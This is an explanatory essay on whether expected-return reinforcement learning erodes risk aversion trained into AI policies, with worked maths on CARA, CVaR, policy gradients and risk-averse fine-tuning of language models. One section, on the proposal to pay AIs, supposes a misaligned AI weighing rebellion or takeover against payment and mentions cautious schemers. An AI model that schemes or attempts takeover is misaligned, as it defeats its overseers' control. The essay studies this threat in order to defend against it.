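# Whether expected-return training erodes risk aversion built into learned policies

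## Risk attitudes, training objectives and learned policies

A risk-averse agent sometimes prefers a sure amount to a gamble with a higher average payoff. Most people are risk-averse with their own money. For example, they buy insurance even though it costs more than it pays back on average. Some AI researchers want to design AI systems to be risk-averse too. But reinforcement learning, the usual method of improving such systems by trial and error, selects for the highest average score regardless of risk. If a developer makes a system risk-averse and then keeps training it for a high average score, the further training may remove the risk aversion. Whether it does depends partly on mathematics and partly on what neural networks learn in practice.

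### Policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behavior in response. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. An episode is a single run at a task, and its return is the sum of the rewards from that run, often with later rewards counting for less.

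Language models fit this scheme with a little adjustment. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, and the reward is a single score for the whole response.

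Expected-return training adjusts the policy π to raise the average return, J(π) = E[R]. A typical procedure samples many episodes, compares the return after each action with the policy's usual return from the same state, and makes the better-than-usual actions more probable. J does not depend on how widely returns vary around their average, so a policy that earns 50 every time has the same J as one that earns 0 or 100 with equal probability. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) accordingly classes the objective as risk-neutral.

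Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has general abilities. One common kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train the model on example answers, fit a reward model to human rankings of its outputs, and then run expected-return training on the reward model's scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. A model can therefore pick up a risk attitude at one stage and go through expected-return training at the next.

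### A sure $40 or a coin flip for $100

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill illustrate what they mean by risk aversion with a choice between $40 for sure and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $50 on average. A risk-neutral agent ranks gambles by average payoff alone, so it would choose the flip over any sure amount below $50.

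Thornley and MacAskill recommend a particular kind of risk aversion as a training target: constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. A CARA agent maximizes the average of the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is its wealth in dollars and α, a positive number, sets how averse it is. The curve climbs steeply, flattens, and never reaches 1. With α = 0.01 and no starting wealth, the sure $40 has utility 1 − exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.330. The coin flip has an average utility of ½ × (1 − exp(−1)) + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.316. The agent takes the $40.

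It was a fairly close call, and the certainty equivalent shows how close. This is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. For a CARA agent facing a random payoff X it is

CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)],

which for the coin flip comes to −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through the same case and note that this agent would flip the coin rather than accept $37, but would decline to flip it if offered $39. It is not timid, either. It prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, since its certainty equivalent for that gamble is about $138. And a milder CARA agent, with α below roughly 0.0082, would take the coin flip over the $40 while still being risk-averse.

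CARA is "constant" because the agent's risk aversion doesn't change with its wealth. If the agent receives $1,000 before it chooses, the exponential term in every outcome is multiplied by the same factor, exp(−10), so its ranking of the options doesn't change. Thornley and MacAskill concede that this makes CARA a bad model of people, who tend to take more risks as they get richer, but they count it as an advantage in an AI.

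Reinforcement learning researchers apply the same formula to returns and call it the entropic risk measure. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) writes the parameter as β, which is positive for risk aversion and negative for risk-seeking. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the plain average. As β becomes very large, it approaches the worst possible outcome, according to *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026). The certainty equivalent of the coin flip therefore falls from $50 toward $0 as β increases from 0.

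A third way to score the gamble comes from finance. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome over the worst fraction τ of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, define the same quantity for losses and offer a homely recipe for it: sort a large sample of outcomes from worst to best and average the bottom slice. Do that with the coin flip. If τ is one half or less, the slice contains nothing but tails, and the CVaR is $0. If τ is larger, the slice contains all the tails and enough of the heads to fill it up:

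CVaR(τ) = (1/τ) × [½ × $0 + (τ − ½) × $100] = $100 − $50/τ.

The sure $40 has a CVaR of $40 at every τ. The flip's CVaR, $100 − $50/τ, equals $40 at τ = 5/6. The agent declines the flip below that threshold (at τ = 0.75 its CVaR is $33.33) and takes it above (at τ = 0.9 its CVaR is $44.44). At τ = 1, CVaR averages over the whole distribution, so the agent is risk-neutral.

CVaR must include only enough of the heads to fill the worst τ fraction of outcomes. A common shortcut instead averages all outcomes at or below the τ-quantile. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) show that this shortcut fails when probability is concentrated on individual outcomes. At τ = 0.6, the quantile of the coin flip is $100, so the shortcut includes every head and gives $50, which would lead the agent to gamble. The correct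 CVaR is $16.67, so the agent declines.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists the utility functions that correspond to all three scores. The average's is a straight line, the entropic measure's is a smooth curve, and CVaR's has a kink, with slope 1/τ below a threshold and zero above it. These shapes affect how agents respond when the stakes change. A CVaR agent makes the same choice when both prizes are multiplied by the same amount, because its score scales with them. A CARA agent may not. If the prizes are a thousand times larger, so that the choice is $40,000 or a coin flip for $100,000, the CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the flip at about $69. If they are 40 cents and a dollar, the same agent gambles, because it is very nearly risk-neutral over such small amounts. Two agents that both decline the original coin flip can therefore choose differently at other stakes.

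### Objective and policy, reward and resources

"Reinforcement learning makes agents risk-neutral" can mean several things, and some of them are true while others are open.

An objective is the quantity that training is meant to increase, and a policy is what training produces. Risk neutrality is a property of the objective J, and it does not determine whether the trained network will choose $40 or a coin flip. A model trained to write code under an average-score objective may never have faced such a choice in training. Even if it has, it may have learned some rule other than risk neutrality that happened to give the same answers there. Thornley and MacAskill discuss this possibility, usually called goal misgeneralization, in which a system can receive accurate rewards throughout training and still acquire a goal its developers did not intend. Likewise, a risk-averse objective does not guarantee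 a policy that acts risk-aversely in new situations.

Reward also differs from resources. Reward is a number inside the training procedure, while resources are things like money and computing power that an agent could use for many purposes. Suppose an agent that maximizes expected reward can take $40 or flip a coin for $100 or nothing. If the reward equals the dollars won, the agent flips the coin. If the reward is 1 − exp(−0.01 × dollars), it takes the $40, which gives a reward of 0.330, compared with an average of 0.316 for the flip. The agent is still risk-neutral about reward, but it is risk-averse about money because reward is a concave function of money, meaning that each extra dollar adds less reward than the last. If the reward were the square of the dollars won, the agent would choose the flip over $40, or even $70.

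Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to be risk-averse about resources. They reject a cheaper scheme in which AIs would be risk-averse about "points", a score that the developer controls, because an AI might also care about something else, and its attitude to that could leave it close to risk-neutral about money or computing power. They also limit the risk aversion to resources that the AI itself controls. Hedge fund traders are mostly careful with their own wealth, but their employers design bonuses so that they take bolder positions with the fund's money. Similarly, an AI that is risk-averse about its own resources could manage a user's money risk-neutrally.

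### Why anyone would build risk aversion in

The older motive is to avoid rare disasters. An average can hide them because many good episodes can offset one terrible one, and *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* lists medical treatment, finance and transportation among the fields where this makes expected return a poor guide. Finance had established measures of bad outcomes well before machine learning used them. Its standard measure, value-at-risk, is the threshold at which the worst cases begin, and Acerbi and Tasche object that it does not reflect how serious the losses beyond that threshold are. CVaR averages those losses, and according to Křetínský and Meggendorfer it had begun to spread to robotics by 2018. Work on control tasks also uses the exponential form, and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) reports risk-sensitive policies that still earn high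 returns.

In text generation, the rare bad outcome is a toxic output. Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to continue hostile film reviews in a positive tone and toxic comments in a civil one, using a CVaR objective instead of average reward. In the GPT-2 experiments they illustrate, the risk-averse version did better than ordinary RLHF, specifically on the most negative prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose degree of risk aversion the user can set afterwards. Both papers concern risk in reward, so a model that avoids toxic text under a CVaR objective need not have any particular attitude to financial risk.

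The newer motive does concern money, and it comes from worries about misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. Thornley and MacAskill assume that such a system has little to lose by rebelling, and propose paying it so that it has something to lose. A risk-neutral AI would require an impractically large payment. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe's resources, it will accept no less than half of them. If it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will keep their word, the offer has to rise to about 98% of the resources.

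Now let the AI be a CARA agent with α = 0.01. A successful rebellion brings it unlimited wealth, but its utility cannot exceed 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. A payment of x dollars that arrives with 51% probability is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)). Cooperation wins when

0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5, which gives x > 100 × ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ $393.18.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough, because the agent prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 is worth the same to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

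The exact value of α matters less than one might expect. With α = 0.000001, the AI is close to risk-neutral over a thousand dollars, and the price of cooperation rises to about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be economical for a very capable system. An extremely risk-averse AI, however, would rather steal $10 with near-certainty than wait for a less certain $394. But whatever the value of α, the AI must think payment more likely than successful rebellion, so an AI that is nearly certain of winning will not take the deal.

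In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one critic argued that a failed takeover by a bolder AI would at least give the world convincing evidence of danger, and that cautious schemers might avoid making deals along with everything else. Thornley replied that waiting for bold AIs to try means accepting a real chance that they succeed, and that a cautious schemer should readily accept a modest payment with few conditions. Both considered it uncertain whether trained risk aversion would carry over to a decision as large as a takeover. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) have since made small language models much more risk-averse at very high stakes by training them at low ones, though not consistently enough for a dependable failsafe.

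### The question and four answers

Suppose the training works, and a model reliably takes the $40. Its developer will probably want to keep improving it at programming or research, and will probably use expected-return training to do so. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that capability training could reward risk attitudes that conflict with the ones they want to instil. Does expected-return training push a risk-averse policy back toward risk neutrality, and under what conditions?

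One position is that expected-return training erodes risk aversion. Choosing a sure $40 over a gamble that averages $50 gives up $10 on average, so a procedure that keeps raising average return will eventually teach the policy to take the gamble. A second position is that expected-return training can leave risk aversion unchanged, or even produce it, depending on what the rewards measure and which choices come up in training. A third accepts that ordinary training may erode risk aversion and proposes payment-augmented reinforcement learning, in which developers would pay the model amounts chosen so that the policy with the highest expected return is also suitably risk-averse in money. A fourth would add risk aversion when the system acts, rather than rely on the trained policy to have it. The system learns a distributional value function, which estimates the full distribution of returns from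 each action, and applies a cautious rule such as CVaR to that estimate when choosing an action.

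## How risk-sensitive objectives train a policy, and where they fail to

The most direct way to make a policy risk-averse is to train it on a risk-averse objective, such as exponential utility or CVaR, instead of the average return. Standard gradient-based training can optimize both. But training can get stuck at a poor policy, or produce one that is averse to risk in an episode's total return but still takes risks freely in individual choices within the episode.

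### Three gradients

Policy-gradient training makes some of the episodes in each sampled batch more likely and others less. For one episode, let

D = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

This is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the actions aₜ more probable in the situations sₜ where the policy took them. Every objective below multiplies D by a weight and averages over episodes. For the expected return, the weight is the return minus a baseline b:

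∇J = E[(R − b) D].

The baseline can be any constant, because D averages to zero over all the episodes the policy generates. Practitioners often use the average return, which makes the estimate less noisy.

Howard and Matheson brought exponential utility into sequential decision problems in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), where they maximized the certainty equivalent of the total reward by dynamic programming. A neural network needs a gradient instead, and it takes only a little calculus. The objective is −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)]. Changing the parameters changes how probable each episode is but not what it pays, so the derivative of E[exp(−βR)] is E[exp(−βR) D]. The logarithm divides this by E[exp(−βR)]. With a constant baseline of 1/β added, the result is

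∇J_β = E[ (1/β) (1 − exp(−βR) / E[exp(−βR)]) D ].

When β is near 0, the weight is close to R minus the average return, which gives the ordinary gradient. At larger β, bad returns get exponentially larger negative weights, and the weight on good returns never exceeds 1/β.

For CVaR, it helps to start from a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR(τ) = the maximum over s of { s − (1/τ) E[max(s − R, 0)] }.

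Here s is a threshold, and only shortfalls below it count. The best s is the τ-quantile q, the return that marks the upper edge of the worst fraction τ. Since s is already at its best value, a small shift in it makes no first-order difference, and it is enough to differentiate the expectation:

∇CVaR(τ) = (1/τ) E[ 1{R ≤ q} (R − q) D ],

where 1{R ≤ q} equals 1 for episodes in the tail and 0 for the rest.

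Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this gradient for reinforcement learning and warned against the obvious shortcut of running the ordinary policy gradient on only the worst episodes. The shortcut fails because D does not average to zero over the tail alone, so the choice of baseline affects the estimate, and the baseline has to be q. Adding a million dollars to every return would greatly change the shortcut's estimate, although it should not change what a policy learns.

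Suppose a policy can choose between $40 and a coin flip for $100, and currently takes the coin flip half the time. In a typical batch, a quarter of the episodes pay $0, half pay $40 and a quarter pay $100. The three gradients weight these episodes as follows.

| Objective | Lost flip ($0) | Sure amount ($40) | Won flip ($100) | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return (b = $45) | −45 | −5 | +55 | gambles more |
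| Exponential utility (β = 0.01) | −47.7 | +1.0 | +45.7 | gambles less |
| CVaR (τ = 0.5) | −80 | 0 | 0 | gambles less |

Averaged over heads and tails, the expected-return gradient gives gambling a weight of +5 and declining a weight of −5. The first of the four positions rests on this push toward gambling. The exponential gradient narrowly reverses it, with −1 for gambling and +1 for declining. The CVaR gradient is computed only from the lost flips.

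Training on a risk-sensitive objective can work well. Tamar and colleagues tested it on a version of Tetris that awarded 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one to four lines at once, which gave players a reason to wait for big clearances. They started two policies with the same ordinary policy-gradient training, then continued training one on the average score and the other on the average of the worst 5% of games. The second policy had a lower average score but did better in its worst games. It was less likely to leave deep wells, which are narrow gaps in the stack that can earn many points when a piece fills them but make the stack taller in the meantime.

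### Successes that training never sees

At τ = 0.05, CVaR training throws away 95% of every batch. That is expensive, and it can also stop learning completely.

With τ = 0.05 instead, the worst 5% of the half-gambling policy's episodes all pay $0, because a quarter of its episodes do, so q is also $0. R − q is then zero for every episode in the tail, and the indicator is zero for the rest, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. This happens even though the policy took the $40 in half of the batch's episodes, and taking it every time would raise its CVaR from $0 to $40.

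Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this "blindness to success" in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and bound the chance of escaping it. If a fraction w > τ of episodes share the lowest return, the chance of escape over n training steps of N episodes each is at most n × exp(−2N(w − τ)²). With w = 0.25, τ = 0.05, N = 400 and a million steps, that is less than one in ten million. To escape, the coin-flip policy would need a batch with fewer than 20 zeros, when about 100 is typical.

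The paper's main test is a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. Crossing the zone loses the agent 6.4 points on average, so the short route still has the best average return, but the long route has the best CVaR at 5%. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes fell into the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst episodes were all ones where the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and lost exactly 32 points. As a result, the agent never learned to take the long route.

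Greenberg and colleagues fix this with two changes. They start at τ = 1, which is ordinary expected-return training, and lower it gradually so that training includes some successes. They also oversample dangerous conditions, such as mazes where the guard imposes a large penalty. Neither change was enough by itself in the maze. With only the gradual schedule, the agent encountered the long route but still learned the short one, because the early phase had rewarded average return. Starting from a policy already trained on expected return, which did no harm in Tetris, also left the maze agent on the short, risk-neutral route. The order of training can therefore matter as well as the final objective.

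In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it, and the objective was performance in the worst 1% of episodes. Standard CVaR training did worse on that measure than ordinary training on the average return. The repaired method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% relative to the baselines, and its agent kept a safer distance. In a third task, renting servers to handle user requests, the standard method always kept eight servers running, while the repaired one kept five and added more when demand peaked. The repaired method assumes that the developer has some control over the training conditions, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than elsewhere. Greenberg and colleagues report similar limits for methods that learn the whole distribution of returns.

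### Plans that the agent would abandon

A different problem arises when an episode contains several decisions. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) defines a decision problem as time-consistent if the original plan remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again after seeing some of the outcomes. Unlike expected return, CVaR of the total return does not have this property.

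Suppose a first coin toss gives the agent $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and then it faces the usual choice between $40 and a flip for $100. Its objective is the CVaR of the total at τ = 0.75. Always declining the flip scores $73.33, and always gambling scores $66.67. The best plan, gambling after tails and declining after heads, scores $80. But if the first toss comes up tails and the agent recalculates CVaR from that point at the same τ, the flip is worth only $33.33, so the agent takes the $40, contrary to its plan.

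*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) calls such behavior irrational. It seems less odd given how CVaR evaluates the plan from the start. Outcomes that follow a first toss of tails make up most of the bad outcomes that CVaR averages over. Among those outcomes, the agent cares only about the plain average, and the flip pays more on average.

Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011), show that the agent has to keep a running threshold to carry out the best plan. The threshold is the s in the formula above minus what the agent has earned so far, with an adjustment if it discounts later rewards. In the example, s is $140. After tails, the agent is still $140 short. The sure $40 would leave it $100 short, while the flip would leave it $140 or $40 short, which is $90 on average, so it gambles. After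 heads, it needs only $40 more, so it takes the sure $40.

An agent that sticks to this threshold does not recompute CVaR at the same τ at every stage, but it is still consistent in a different sense. Bäuerle and Ott suggest that one can regard s, not τ, as the measure of its caution. This approach requires extra memory and computation. In their example, a gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning whatever she stakes. If she cares about the worst 88% or so of outcomes, she bets everything each time and ends with either 160 units or nothing. If she cares about the worst 2.5%, she never bets. Finding the right policy for levels in between requires solving a full decision problem for every candidate threshold. Recent work such as *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) still tracks the accumulated cost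 as part of the agent's situation.

A network given only the current situation cannot follow such a policy, however long it trains. In the two-toss example, its best policy is to always decline, for $73.33. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris player that chose its moves from the current board alone, and still considered the results sensible.

Exponential utility avoids the problem as long as later rewards are not discounted, because past earnings, like existing wealth, do not affect how the agent ranks its remaining options. With β = 0.01, the agent takes the $40 whether the first toss lands heads or tails, so it does not need to remember the result.

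This no longer holds with discounting. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%. Seen from three steps away, the choice is between a certain $29.16 and a flip for $72.90. At these smaller stakes the agent's certainty equivalent for the flip is about $29.95, so it plans to gamble. But if it restarts its discounting when the choice arrives, it takes the $40. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) finds that the optimal policy for exponential utility with time preference need not be stationary, meaning that the best action in a given situation can depend on the date. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* mention that the right solution depends on how one interprets discounting.

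### Two hundred coin flips

Now suppose every episode contains 200 independent copies of the running example. An agent that always declines ends with exactly $8,000. An agent that always gambles averages $10,000, with a standard deviation of 50 × √200, or about $707. The worst 5% of its totals average about $8,540.

So at τ = 0.05, always gambling beats always declining. For a single copy, the sure amount scores $40 under the same objective and the gamble scores nothing. The ranking changes because the average gain from gambling grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the spread of the total grows only with the square root of that number. The two rules score equally at a little over 100 copies. The agent is risk-averse about the total, but at this scale that hardly restrains its individual choices, so someone who watched it gamble 200 times in a row would reasonably conclude that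 it was risk-neutral. A developer who trains on CVaR therefore also sets the policy's risk attitude by deciding how many choices go into one episode.

Whether training reaches the better rule depends on where it starts. If a policy without memory gambles with the same probability p on each of the 200 copies, its CVaR first falls as p rises from zero, because a few gambles increase the spread faster than the average. The CVaR begins to rise only when p passes roughly 0.14. With exact gradients, training would therefore push a policy that starts below that point back to always declining, and one that starts above it toward gambling every time. A policy that can keep a running total does better than either, by gambling until the remaining sure amounts are enough to reach its threshold and then taking them.

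For a CARA agent, by contrast, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. With α = 0.01, it values 200 flips at 200 × $37.99, or about $7,600. This is less than $8,000, or $40 per flip, and the agent values any number of flips at less than $40 each.

The economist Paul Samuelson proved a more general version in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He recalls offering lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. Samuelson agreed that 100 bets would almost certainly leave his colleague ahead. But they could also cost him $10,000, and a high probability of gain isn't sufficient for someone who maximizes expected utility. Samuelson's theorem is that if such an agent would refuse the bet at every level of wealth the sequence could reach, it must refuse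 the whole sequence. The proof works backward. The agent would refuse the last bet whatever had happened before, which leaves a sequence one bet shorter, and the same reasoning then rules out each earlier bet.

The condition about wealth is essential, and Samuelson warned against applying the theorem without it. A person who would accept the single bet when richer may reasonably accept a long series. Wealth doesn't affect a CARA agent's choice, so the condition holds whenever the agent refuses the bet once. Ross (1999) recounts in *Adding Risks* that some behavioral researchers think it wrongheaded to turn down a long run of good bets out of loyalty to expected utility theory.

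Samuelson also thought that his colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them, and should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over such small amounts, so the agent accepts. Likewise, the CARA agent that declines 200 full-sized flips would accept all 200 if each were a two-hundredth of the size.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

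In the work that applies CVaR training to language models, "risk" means harmful or negative text, and the model never chooses between a safe option and a lottery. The return varies because prompts differ and the model samples its words at random. The model can improve its worst cases just by writing polite text more consistently.

Chaudhary and colleagues built their method on that of Greenberg and colleagues. They first fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic examples, so that it has successes to learn from. They then begin reinforcement learning on full batches and gradually shrink the part they use until only the lowest-return responses remain. Throughout, they penalize the model for moving away from the starting model. Besides the tasks on film reviews and toxic comments, they used a third based on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations.

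Their tests concentrate on the worst prompts. For film reviews, these are openings that a sentiment classifier scores at −2.5 or below. GPT-2's continuations of them scored −2.61 on average before any fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. On the two toxicity tasks, where higher is also better, the risk-averse version scored 2.06 and 2.83, compared with 1.69 and 2.56 for ordinary RLHF. GPT-J, a larger model, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 on the reviews in a single run. Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on the reviews.

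Risk aversion may not explain these gains. The algorithm picks the lowest returns from a batch of different prompts, so it selects hard prompts as well as unlucky responses, and the model gets extra practice on the hard prompts. It also omits the quantile subtraction that Tamar and colleagues' gradient requires. Chaudhary and colleagues report that their model beat ordinary RLHF over all prompts, including the easy ones, whereas pure risk aversion should usually lower the average return, as it did in Tetris. Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra practice, or from the model moving further from its starting point.

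*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, separates the two sources of variation better. It samples several responses to each prompt and applies CVaR across those responses. A small network learns the threshold s in the formula above, so episodes don't need to be sorted. The user sets τ when running the model, and a second small network converts τ into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% more parameters. The main experiments use Pythia-70M, a very small model, with further tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

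The researchers trained the model at τ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the values in between. On a task that penalizes harmful answers, the worst 20% of its responses averaged 8.54 for safety. A model trained specifically for τ = 0.2 with Chaudhary and colleagues' method scored 8.58. The untrained model scored 0.98 when the prompt specified how cautious to be. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, the single adjustable model and the specialized ones performed about equally well.

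Among the specialized models, the one trained at τ = 0.9, which is close to expected-return training, scored 5.57 on its worst 20% of answers, against 8.48 for the one trained at τ = 0.1. But the τ = 0.1 model also scored higher on the worst 80% (9.14 against 8.74), where the τ = 0.9 model should have had the advantage. Concentrating on the worst answers seems to have been better training overall, at least on this task, so the gap between the two models is not a clean measure of how much they differ in risk aversion.

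## The case that expected-return training removes risk aversion

Expected-return training pushes against caution whenever caution lowers a policy's average return. This argument applies however the policy became risk-averse, and it doesn't require the model to reconsider its preferences.

### One choice and one parameter

Suppose a policy faces only the choice between $40 and a coin flip for $100, and its reward is the number of dollars it wins. It gambles with probability

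p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)),

where θ, called a logit, is its only adjustable parameter. At θ = 0 the policy gambles half the time, and lower values make gambling rarer. Its average return is J = 50p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 10p. The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so

dJ/dθ = (50 − 40) × p(1 − p) = 10p(1 − p).

The 10 is the difference in average payoff. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy often tries both options and close to zero when it nearly always picks the same one. The gradient is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so training keeps raising θ until the policy almost always gambles. A policy that never gambled would have a gradient of zero and would not change, but a policy with finite logits always has some chance of gambling.

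Under exponential utility with β = 0.01, the gradient has the opposite sign. The flip's certainty equivalent is about $2 less than the sure $40, and the gradient is about −2p(1 − p), so training makes gambling less frequent.

The gradient toward gambling is larger when caution costs more. If the sure amount were $49, the gradient would be p(1 − p), but it can be far larger when the stakes are high. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 prefers a sure $70 to a coin flip for $100,000, giving up $49,930 on average. If that choice came up in training, the gradient toward flipping would be 49,930p(1 − p). This is a problem for the safety proposal, which relies on AIs being cautious about very large prizes.

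### How fast the policy changes

With a learning rate of 1 in continuous time, θ rises at the rate 10p(1 − p). The time to get from an initial probability p₀ to one half is therefore

T = (1/10) × [2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) + (1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀)].

This takes about 2.5 units of time from p₀ = 0.05 and about 101 from p₀ = 0.001. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio is informative. When p₀ is small, the time T is roughly 1/(10p₀), so if a policy initially gambles a tenth as often, its risk aversion takes about ten times as long to erode.

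A nearly deterministic policy erodes slowly because it rarely gambles, and so rarely gets evidence that gambling returns more on average. A policy that gambles with probability p = 0.001 has about a two-thirds chance of not gambling once in a batch of 400 episodes. Its probability of gambling takes about 90 of the 101 units to rise from 0.1% to 1%, then rises to 50% in the remaining 11. A developer who checked the policy at intervals could therefore see almost no change for most of the run.

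Exploration can shorten the wait. Developers often add randomness during training so that the policy keeps trying alternatives, for example by raising the sampling temperature, a number that divides every logit before the model picks an action. The table compares sampling and training at the normal temperature with doing both at double that temperature.

| Initial chance of gambling | Time to reach 50% | Time at double temperature |
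|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 15 |
| 0.0001% | about 100,000 | about 406 |

The extra randomness slightly slows the policy that already gambles 5% of the time but greatly affects the most cautious policies.

Shared parameters have a similar effect, because most parameters in a neural network influence many choices at once. Suppose every episode contains two choices, each with a $10 difference in average payoff, and a single parameter raises both logits by the same amount. The policy initially gambles 0.1% of the time on the first choice and 5% of the time on the second. In under 2.5 units, training raises these rates to 1.9% and 50%. The first choice reaches 50% in under 9 units in total. Trained separately, it would take about 95 units to reach 1.9% and 101 to reach 50%. Real networks share parameters less completely, so the example shows the direction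 of the effect rather than its likely size.

A model's overall success rate is a poor guide to how fast its caution would erode. In one set of tests with altered question formats, the best model that Dhoot and colleagues trained chose the option suited to a CARA agent about 95% of the time. It might have had a 5% chance of choosing wrongly on every question, in which case its caution would erode quickly. Or it might have been almost certain to choose correctly on most questions and wrong on the rest, in which case most of its cautious choices would be much harder to shift.

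### A habit of calculating averages

Most capability training doesn't offer the model money, so the gradient above cannot act directly on its financial choices. But ordinary tasks can involve risk in reward. In their Forethought report, Thornley and MacAskill give the example of a length penalty, under which a model may have to choose between a short answer and a long one that is more likely to succeed. Suppose success earns a reward of 1. A short answer that succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.80. A long answer that succeeds 98% of the time but always loses 0.19 to the penalty averages 0.79. A model that is averse to risk in reward could reasonably prefer the long answer, but expected-return training will teach it to give the short one.

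Training a model to give shorter answers need not change its choices about money, but it could if the model learns a general method. In many tasks, such as card games, trading and planning under uncertainty, a model earns reward by estimating the average result of each option and picking the highest. Training strengthens the reasoning steps that lead to reward, and the model can apply those steps to choices it never saw in training. Offered $40 or the coin flip for $100, it would calculate that the flip pays $50 on average, which is more than $40, and gamble.

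Some evidence fits this account. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that models trained for mathematical reasoning choose between gambles much as an expected-payoff maximizer would. But when they compared successive training stages of open models, they saw no systematic effect of reinforcement learning, and they suspect the initial supervised fine-tuning causes the difference. If so, models may learn this behavior by imitating worked solutions rather than from expected-return training.

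A model that can calculate averages well doesn't necessarily choose by them. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model with about 10 million parameters on a million calculations of the kind used to find expected values, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. They used its internal representations to predict human choices between gambles. In one large dataset, the representations accounted for about 71% of the variation in those choices, compared with 21% for an untrained version. People are not risk-neutral, so information learned from expected-value arithmetic can evidently support choice rules other than maximizing expected value. But the preferences came from the human data used to fit the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show what the model itself would choose.

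An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) also has to calculate averages, but of utility rather than dollars. The habit argument is therefore strongest for tasks that reward choosing the option with the highest average dollar payoff, and weaker for tasks that reward only the calculation, such as a mathematics problem that asks for the expected value of a gamble.

A model with this habit might also reason its way out of risk aversion, for example because it or its many copies will face the same gamble many times. Thornley and MacAskill reply that repeating a gamble does not change a CARA agent's decision, as in the case of the 200 coin flips. They add that the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which protects it from money pumps (sequences of trades that exploit inconsistent preferences to leave an agent worse off). This is a good answer to the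 worry that a reflective model would change its mind, but these properties do not protect against gradient updates, which can change a model's preferences whether or not the model has a reason to change them.

### The rest of the training run

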